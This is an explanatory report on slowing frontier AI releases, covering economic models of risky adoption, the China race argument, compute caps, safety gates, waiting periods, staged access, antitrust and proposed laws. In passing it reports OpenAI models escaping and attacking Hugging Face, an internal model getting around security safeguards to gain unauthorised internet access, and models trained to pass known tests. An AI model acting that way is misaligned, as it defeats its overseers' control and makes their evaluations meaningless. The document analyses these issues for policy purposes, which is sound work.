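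The figure of $2 billion a month may overstate the cost of waiting, because customers can keep using older models or a rival's, and lose only the new model's improvement over those. But if the new model would have saved lives, some of that loss is irreversible too.

### Gradual adoption of a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a powerful technology before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. In their model, every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, some industries can switch back, but others can't and go on causing damage. The damage grows as the technology improves, because a more capable tool does more harm when people misuse it.

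Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the main example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 uneventful years, the estimated chance falls to about 8 percent. An industry should switch to the technology once the extra output it would gain in a year exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is that year, how likely the industry is to be stuck with the technology, and how much damage would follow.

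The least dangerous industries should therefore switch to the new technology first, and the others should follow at an increasing rate. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the industries using the technology couldn't switch back, and that a disaster would cause damage worth one to five times an industry's output. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. Under their formula, only about 3 percent of industries would be using it halfway through that period.

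If the technology improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because the potential for damage also grows faster, and a short delay gives up relatively little when the gains will keep growing for decades. If the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster improvement calls for faster adoption instead.

A tax on each industry equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore would slow private adoption to this pace, but governments would need detailed knowledge to set it. A simpler policy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen, and allow it in the others.

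This supports restricting dangerous uses more directly than delaying a whole model. A company can't easily confine a general-purpose model to safe industries, but it can approximate this by withholding particular abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra. The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the true values of their inputs are hugely uncertain, and that faster adoption can become the better choice if regulation prevents misuse. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

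### When people learn from use

Gans changes that last assumption. In his model, people can discover a harm only by using AI, and the more widely they use it, the more likely they are to notice the harm. Under this assumption, releasing AI sooner can be better than delaying it.

Suppose that full adoption of an AI system brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, and that there is a 40 percent chance the system is harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 30 in each period. The expected damage is 12 per period, so a society that could not learn whether the system was harmful would never adopt it. But if society adopts the system fully, it finds out by the end of the first period. It expects to lose 2 in that period. In the second, it has a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 from a harmless system, and otherwise it stops using the system, so it expects to gain 6. The expected gain over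 both periods is 4, so society should adopt the system despite the expected loss in the first.

The conclusion changes if society can't stop using the system. Applying Gans's assumptions to the same figures, and ignoring the preference for earlier benefits, gives these results for the first period:

| Chance that the system is harmful | If society can reverse adoption | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
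| 30 percent | Adopt fully | Adopt about 58 percent |
| 40 percent | Adopt fully | Don't adopt |

When adoption is irreversible and the risk is moderate, it is best to start small and expand if nothing goes wrong. AI companies can do this through iterative release, in which they give a model to a small group, watch what happens and then widen access. If a model gave dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000, a trial with a million conversations would produce about ten cases, enough for the company to notice the problem before the model reached everyone.

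Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, argues that the harm from misinformation, disrupted education or lost jobs is hard to assess until a model is in real use. These harms depend on how millions of people change their behaviour, which a laboratory can't reproduce. Gans also notes that some apparent harms may fade. For example, a model that makes students' work harder to grade may later give them better personal tuition, so testing only its first effects could keep a useful product off the market.

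Learning from use is much less suited to catastrophes. People should find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon before someone uses it to make one. A small trial might not give any warning, because the company would probably choose trustworthy users, and the danger comes from the rare untrustworthy one. Gans was mainly concerned with more familiar harms, such as job losses and misinformation. For biological weapons and loss of control, there is still a strong case under his model for testing before release, because the harm is hard to reverse and laboratory tests can reveal at least part of it.

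Wide use can also reveal a harm too late. An article in Business & Finance gives the example of the inventor Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Both were useful, but leaded petrol caused lead poisoning and Freon damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned them. Testing refrigerators in a laboratory would not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer, and by the time anyone knew about it, people had been releasing Freon for decades.

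Long gaps between releases are also risky. If companies keep improving their models in private, the public may face one large jump in capability instead of several small ones. Bostrom similarly argues that if chips and methods keep improving during a pause in AI development, progress could be explosive when the pause ends, and people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems. A company can reduce this risk by releasing a weaker version of its model while holding back the strongest one.

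### Growth, longer lives and the risk of extinction

Some economists have asked how much risk of human extinction the possible benefits of AI would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year, five times the normal American rate, but carry a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so a 1 percent chance of extinction is equivalent to losing about 6 percent of consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so it makes sense to start using the AI. If the chance is 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, and society should not use the AI at all.

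As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How long society should go on using the AI depends on how quickly this happens, which economists measure as risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, society should accept the 1 percent annual risk for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, but humanity would have a one in three chance of going extinct. At a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent total risk of extinction.

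Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept in exchange for permanently faster growth. The answer is very different if AI also halves the death rate:

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10 percent a year | The same growth, with the death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because they are the same kind of good that extinction would destroy. Once someone is rich, extra income adds little to their welfare, but an extra decade of life is still valuable.

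Slowing releases could delay medical benefits, and there is strong reason to take that seriously. Amodei, who supports slowing down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 31 million in six months. He calculates that if superintelligence could keep people as healthy as 20-year-olds, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 1,400. On these figures, if the only choices were to launch it immediately or never, launching would raise average life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded 97 percent.

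However, the options usually include delaying AI until it is safer, which Jones acknowledges his models leave out. The economist Tom Houlden added pauses to the analysis in *The AI Dilemma*, an online extension of Jones's paper. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that some pauses were worthwhile. When Bostrom allows for waiting, he too finds that a delay is often best, though usually only for months or a few years. Waiting is most useful when safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, people die during the wait for little gain in safety.

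Bostrom's calculations count only people alive today. If future generations also count, extinction would be a much greater loss, and a longer delay would be justified. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that the narrower view is correct.

The figures also have little bearing on the release of an ordinary model. Delaying a new coding assistant for six months would not cause 31 million deaths, because releasing it would not have prevented them. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. A company could also preserve some of a model's most valuable benefits by giving medical researchers early access while delaying its public release.

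### Would slowing down let China catch up?

The objection that has most influenced American policy is that careful companies would slow down and Chinese ones would not. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks and other prominent figures in Silicon Valley made this argument on the day the four leading labs endorsed a slower pace. President Trump agreed. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that he refused to slow development because the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. The Chinese government also dismissed the labs' appeals, describing them as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook".

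Amodei accepts much of the objection. He writes that democracies can slow down by no more than their companies' lead over China's, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead and endanger national security. If the lead were eight months, for example, American companies could slow their development by six months and still be ahead, but a year's delay would put them behind.

The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that a lead gained by abandoning safety rules doesn't last, because AI capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also argues that good rules need not slow innovation, since clear requirements reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. He adds that racing makes a country less secure, because it spreads tools for cyberattacks and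 biological weapons and encourages the deployment of systems that nobody can control.

The third reply is the strongest. A biological weapon made with the help of an American model would threaten Americans whether or not their country was ahead. The second is a good defence of disclosure and testing rules but a poor one of delay, which necessarily slows a developer down. Much of the research on whether regulation hurts innovation concerns environmental rules such as car emission standards, which didn't require car makers to stop selling cars for six months.

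The small gap suggests that reckless speed gains little, since rivals soon catch up, but it also means American companies have little room to slow down under Amodei's rule. Abiri's figures come from 2025, and a gap in test scores is hard to convert into a lead in months.

The lead also depends on more than speed. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips the most important controllable factor that could allow China to close the gap. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of export controls. If Anthropic is right, a government could protect the lead by restricting chip exports and use some of the time this lead provides for safety. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason for some caution about its advice.

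*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China is trying to catch up in chips, and the essay predicts that it will do best at applying AI, for example in manufacturing. American releases help this strategy when Chinese companies can study and imitate the models. Delaying a release could therefore slow Chinese progress somewhat, particularly where Chinese developers train cheaper models on the outputs of American ones.

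A delayed release also doesn't directly weaken a company's ability to build the next model. It reduces revenue, which pays for chips and research, and it may let a Chinese product win customers abroad. Both harms are smaller and slower to appear than the loss of a technical lead. The China argument is therefore much stronger against slowing development than against holding back a finished model for a month or two.

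The best answer to the objection would be an agreement covering both countries. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told TechRadar that one side will slow down only if it believes the other will too. He compared it to the nuclear arms race, in which rival powers eventually began discussing limits because the consequences had become so serious.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

A company that delays a release can keep using the model internally, including to build its successor. Mills reported in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear their companies' strongest unreleased models are too unsafe to release, but withholding those models does not reduce the danger from using them inside the companies.

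According to Faisal (2026), writing for the technology news site Paktechstan, employees are debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited group, or stop training more powerful models. Neither company had announced a plan to do any of these. Keeping a model internal would protect the public from criminals who might use it, but not from the model itself if it escaped, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face.

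Suppose, as in the break-even example, that a model has a 4 percent chance of causing a $500 billion loss, but that half of the risk comes from internal use. Delaying the release can then remove at most 2 percentage points of risk. A six-month delay has to remove more than 2.4 points to be worthwhile, so it would fall short even if it made the release perfectly safe. If the company also restricted its own use of the model, the delay could reduce both halves of the risk and might be worthwhile.

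Keeping models private has other drawbacks. Outside researchers can't examine them, and the public can't prepare for abilities it doesn't know about. Meanwhile, the company has a tool that nobody else has. If that tool speeds up its research, a long delay could widen the gap between what the company can do and what outsiders understand.

But some internal use is necessary, because safety researchers have to work with the model to find its flaws. Bostrom's case for a short pause before deployment assumes that researchers will study the model and use it to help with their work. A company could allow this in a closely monitored environment while barring the use of the model to train its successor. The restriction would make the delay safer, but it would also slow development and so reduce the lead over China, which delaying release alone would not do.

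## How could releases be slowed, and who would decide?

A company or a government can slow frontier AI by limiting the resources that go into research, making each model pass a safety test, imposing a waiting period, or giving a new model to selected users first. Waiting periods and limits on research resources mainly slow development, early access for selected users slows only the release, and a safety test can delay either. In the United States, companies still make most of these decisions, although Anthropic's chief executive has asked Congress to take over some of them.

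In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Leicht (2026) divides pacing into input limits, safety gates and speed limits, and would combine all three in sequence. He distinguishes pacing from safety regulation because a government could slow progress without setting any safety standard, to give software defenders and legislators time to adjust. He thinks technology enthusiasts might prefer this, because fast progress could frighten politicians into something close to nationalisation.

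### Input limits

An input limit caps the resources a company may use to make its models more capable. The usual candidate is computing power, because outsiders can count chips more easily than they can track ideas.

The most detailed version is in Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and a cap would limit the share that goes to capabilities research. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing power, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and other research, such as safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent.

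Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid run of AI-driven improvements) by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent a disaster, so they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

An input limit slows development but may speed up deployment. Customers in the example get more than twice as much computing power, and the limit doesn't stop the company from releasing a dangerous model it has already built. This makes the idea easier for companies to accept. Leicht notes Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that Meta might shift computing power from research to running its products.

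Leicht also thinks such limits look fairly easy to game. A company could record a training experiment as customer service or, as Anthropic did in 2026, find methods that achieve more with the same computation. An auditor can count chips but has to judge what each job was for. Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure addresses one trick by listing how much of the company's customer work is also used for training.

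A cap on the share of computing power a company uses for research also weakens as the company grows. Suppose its total computing power doubles every year. Cutting the research share from 64 to 15 percent would at first remove about three quarters of its research computation. But after a little over two years, the company would have as much computing power for research as it did before the cut. To prevent this, regulators would have to lower the cap regularly or limit the absolute amount.

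### Safety gates

A safety gate can come before training, internal use or release, and its position determines what it slows. A gate before release would delay Heron's release for the month its makers need to finish the pathogen safeguards. The gate would have to come before internal use to also stop Heron from writing code for its successor during that month.

With a gate, the length of the delay depends on the company's own progress, so a company that finishes its safeguards in a week waits a week. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei is open to limits on research computation but more "enthusiastic" about gates, because they give companies an incentive to build safer technology. A limit on computation restricts a careful company as much as a careless one.

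Companies can most easily evade a testing requirement if they write the test or choose the examiner. They can also train a model to do well on a test they know in advance. If the requirement applies only to releases, they can still use a failing model internally. Regulators could respond by using tests that companies haven't seen and having evaluators watch the model during ordinary work.

A condition for release can also be impossible to meet. Testers can check whether a model refuses requests for help with a pathogen, but nobody has a test that proves a highly capable model will stay under control. A law that required such proof would in effect ban highly capable models indefinitely, but accepting weak evidence instead would let almost every model pass.

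### Speed limits

A speed limit makes a company wait regardless of its test results, or caps how much capability may grow. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes two versions that restrict the use of AI in AI research. Under a three-month lag, researchers may use only models that are at least three months old, or no more capable than those the company had three months earlier. Under a freeze, they may never use a model above a set level of capability.

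elifland and romeo judge a cap on research computation about as good as a lag or freeze, or slightly better. The cap slows research immediately, while a lag or freeze has larger long-term benefits, so they would ideally use both. The researcher Evan Hubinger, whom they are answering, would rather block internal use than reallocate computing power.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed another kind of cap on 30 November 2026. They want limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and those limits would change over time, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

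Requiring a company to wait before using a new model in its own research slows development without necessarily delaying the model's release. The company could still sell the model on the day it finished training. Competitors could then buy access and use the model in their own research, unless the rule also covered models bought from other companies.

Companies could evade a lag by making many small upgrades, each too minor to start a new waiting period. They could also describe capabilities research as safety research, which Anthropic's own rule exempts. The two are often hard to distinguish, since training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful. An inspector could see from company logs which model ran which job and when, but would need expertise to judge each job's purpose.

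### Staged access

Under staged access, a company gives a new model to a small group first and widens access later. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and OpenAI did it with the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. This delays general release but has little direct effect on development. The company can earn money from its first customers immediately, which probably explains why companies already use staged access though no law requires it.

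The main danger is that access spreads. A trusted customer's employee may misuse the model or share an account, and a thief who copies the weights can use the model without one. The company may also widen the group so quickly that the stages barely slow the release. An auditor could check for this by comparing dated customer lists with a plan the company published before launch.

Someone also has to choose the first users. A company may favour its largest customers over the volunteers who maintain important free software, and officials may favour their political allies. The head start ends once another developer publishes a similar model. Leicht warns that a version anyone can download could appear while defenders are still dealing with the effects of Mythos.

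### How slowing down became an industry position

By the summer of 2026, the main worry behind these proposals was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models with little or no human help. On 4 June, Anthropic published a report on its progress towards this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the report arguably more important than the government's order that month restricting the company's models.

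On 28 July, a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

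Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. Berkowitz reports that the heads of competing companies responded the same day. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed.

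The executives may also have had commercial and political motives. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would have suited Anthropic, and that is a good reason not to let the executives set the pace alone.

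### What the companies have done

Four days after the endorsements, TechRadar complained in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that nobody had named a frontier model that would arrive later as a result. Soon afterwards, in September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the same month, also after a specific failure.

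Anthropic announced a broader set of measures on 30 November:

- It moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January at the earliest.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects and blocks dangerous requests.
- It limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
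- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable.

The six-week delay concerns a model that Anthropic hasn't started to train. The pause in releases affects finished models, has already pushed back some launches, and has no announced end date. Some news reports confused these measures. CyberScoop, for example, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release.

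Anthropic also imposed a kind of input limit by reassigning staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that dozens of technical staff had left the core capabilities teams for safety and security work, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The staff therefore had useful work to do, though the count doesn't measure how serious the issues were.

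Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent, at $98.85, on the morning of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company had gone public earlier in November, and its shares had recently fallen below their initial price of $83. One morning's trading is some evidence, though weak, that a leading company can announce a delay without alarming its shareholders.

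The rest of the industry hasn't clearly followed. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin notes, even though Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace in September.

### Anthropic's rules for itself and for everyone

Amodei announced these measures in an essay that also proposed five principles for a federal law. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises the principles, which ask for much more than Anthropic currently does alone:

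| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes regular risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed testers, with the power to block releases and internal training | Outside tests, but the testers can't block anything |
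| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with employee-like access at each company | Admits METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve the next | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment above set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Has paused general releases and delayed its next training run |

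The gap is clearest in the speed limit, where the proposed legal wait is four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14 days. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of investor pressure and competition with other companies. Amodei may extend the 14 days later, but he thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 75 days alone could lose its lead.

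Parekh notes that Anthropic describes its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore drop the 14-day wait, as it did in February with its promise to pause training. A law would remove that option for Anthropic and its competitors.

### How much time would the waits buy?

If a company trains four frontier models a year, waiting 14 days before each release adds up to 56 days a year. Waiting 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, adds up to 300. He says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months (about 180 to 365 days) ahead of China. At first sight, a year of 75-day waits could use up a six-month lead and most of a twelve-month one.

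These totals are upper limits, because a wait only stops the company from using the new model for capabilities research. The company can still sell the model, use it for safety work and do capabilities research with its predecessor. If the new model would have made research 20 percent faster, the company does as much research in 75 days without it as it would have done in 62.5 days with it, so the wait delays its research by 12.5 days.

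| Cost over four models | 14-day waits | 75-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| If research stopped completely | 56 days | 300 days |
| If the newest model would double research speed | 28 days | 150 days |
| If the newest model would add 20 percent | 9 days | 50 days |

METR's findings suggest that the middle row is close to the largest direct loss the waits could cause today. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Losing all of that help would cut the speed of improvement by almost half, but a company that waits can still use its older models and loses only the extra help the newest one would give.

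The drawbacks of waiting would grow if each new model contributed much more to research than the last, which is the situation Amodei worries about. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A fixed wait would slow progress only a little while AI gave researchers modest help, but much more once AI did most of the research.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were short because research continued with the best AI already in use, which was only slightly behind the newest. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waits wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Their result depends on a forecast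 nobody can check yet, but their explanation also holds in the simple arithmetic.

Some critics want a much greater slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that six more generations of Claude remain once recursive self-improvement takes off, so six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop.

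The lead over China also limits how often companies can use these waits. A company can use up a six-month lead only once, while a legally required wait would apply to every new model. But the lead would probably shrink by less than the length of the delay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies would then have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

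### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

If waiting alone is costly, the leading companies could agree to wait together, but American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the earlier example of two competing firms, each earned 46 when both released early and 50 when both waited. Their agreement to wait would protect outsiders from accidents, but it would also raise the firms' earnings while customers waited longer for new products. The agreement could look to a court much like a cartel that held back better products to protect its profits.

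A company can legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic has done, and several companies can legally reach the same decision separately. Companies face legal risk when one's delay depends on another's promise.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a way for frontier developers to slow releases together. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its research and other developers learn of the result. Those developers also pause related work while researchers study the danger and put precautions in place. Sharing the warning is fairly easy to defend as a safety measure, but under this scheme a company would also have to stop work because a competitor's model failed a test, even if its own models had not.

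Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September 2026, six days after the chief executives' endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

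The public statements alone look like weak evidence of a deal, because the executives endorsed a direction without naming a model, a date or a length of delay. But the lawsuit makes it riskier for the four companies to go further. If they settled on a 75-day wait among themselves, they would have the specific agreement that their statements lacked. A private agreement that is more useful for slowing AI may therefore also cause more legal trouble.

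Most of the antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make clear that companies may share test results and warnings but may not agree on release dates, though it wouldn't stop customers from suing. An exemption would allow more cooperation, but companies might use it to cover ordinary collusion.

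A law that required the wait would avoid most of this problem. Companies would be obeying the government, so they wouldn't need to make promises to one another, and a company that wanted to rush couldn't refuse to take part.

### A power to block models

Congress may not wait for a perfect design. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 8 percent think it is developing too slowly (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). Leicht warns that frightened politicians without a workable plan will choose a blunt measure, such as shutting down a company or banning all new models.

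The most direct legal route is to let an official or a licensed tester block a dangerous model. Amodei's June proposal covered releases, but his November principles extend the power to training inside the company. According to CyberScoop, he suggests Congress could let the federal centre that already tests models decide when a pause is necessary.

This route aims the delay at the models that need it, but it depends most on scarce testers and is most open to political pressure. Officials would also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public would blame them if a model they approved caused a disaster, but might never notice the benefits of a model they held back.

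### A waiting period or a cap in law

A legal waiting period needs far less judgement. An agency would have to decide whether a new model was significantly more capable than the last and then count the days. This would leave officials little room to punish a company they dislike.

But the same simplicity makes the rule crude, because a careful company would wait as long as a careless one, and 60 days may be too long for some models and much too short for others. The rule also wouldn't delay a public release, so legislators who mainly feared criminals getting access to a new model would need a separate rule.

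A legal cap on research computation would slow progress sooner, but it would give the government a say in how companies use their most valuable resource. It also couldn't start without reliable figures. Congress could therefore begin by requiring the audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose. These would show officials and the public how much computing power goes to capabilities and how much to safety, and Congress could set a cap later.

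States could act too. California's November recommendations include a possible cap on the use of AI to design its successors, which could stand only if Congress allowed it. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and would let federal law override state rules only on the specific matters that federal law already covers.

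### A ban on superintelligence

The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, whereas under the other routes a company could eventually go ahead with a powerful model if it waited or met a standard. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

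Supporters of a ban can argue that no amount of waiting makes a system safe if nobody knows how to control it. Häggström reasons this way when he says the car must stop. A ban would also spare officials from judging each superintelligent model.

Someone would still have to decide which systems the ban covers. The libertarian magazine Reason argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would catch systems people already use. Companies may have to withdraw useful products if the list of precursor traits is broad, but if it is narrow, developers can build systems that barely avoid the ban and dispute whether it applies to them.

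Amodei objects that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Supporters of an American ban would therefore need a matching agreement with China and a way to verify it. In the July letter, staff asked the government to start developing such tools.

In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. It would not affect ordinary chatbots, but AI already helps people build new models, so legislators would have to decide how much help to allow. A rule against any help would prohibit routine work at every leading company, while companies could easily satisfy a rule against AI working entirely alone by keeping one person nominally in charge. Leicht suggests that an enforced speed limit could achieve much the same thing without setting that threshold, because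 a company whose models improved themselves too quickly would break the limit regardless of the method.

Neither ban is likely to become law soon without the support of President Trump, who opposes slowing down. Sanders was still pressing for a ban in early December, when he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).
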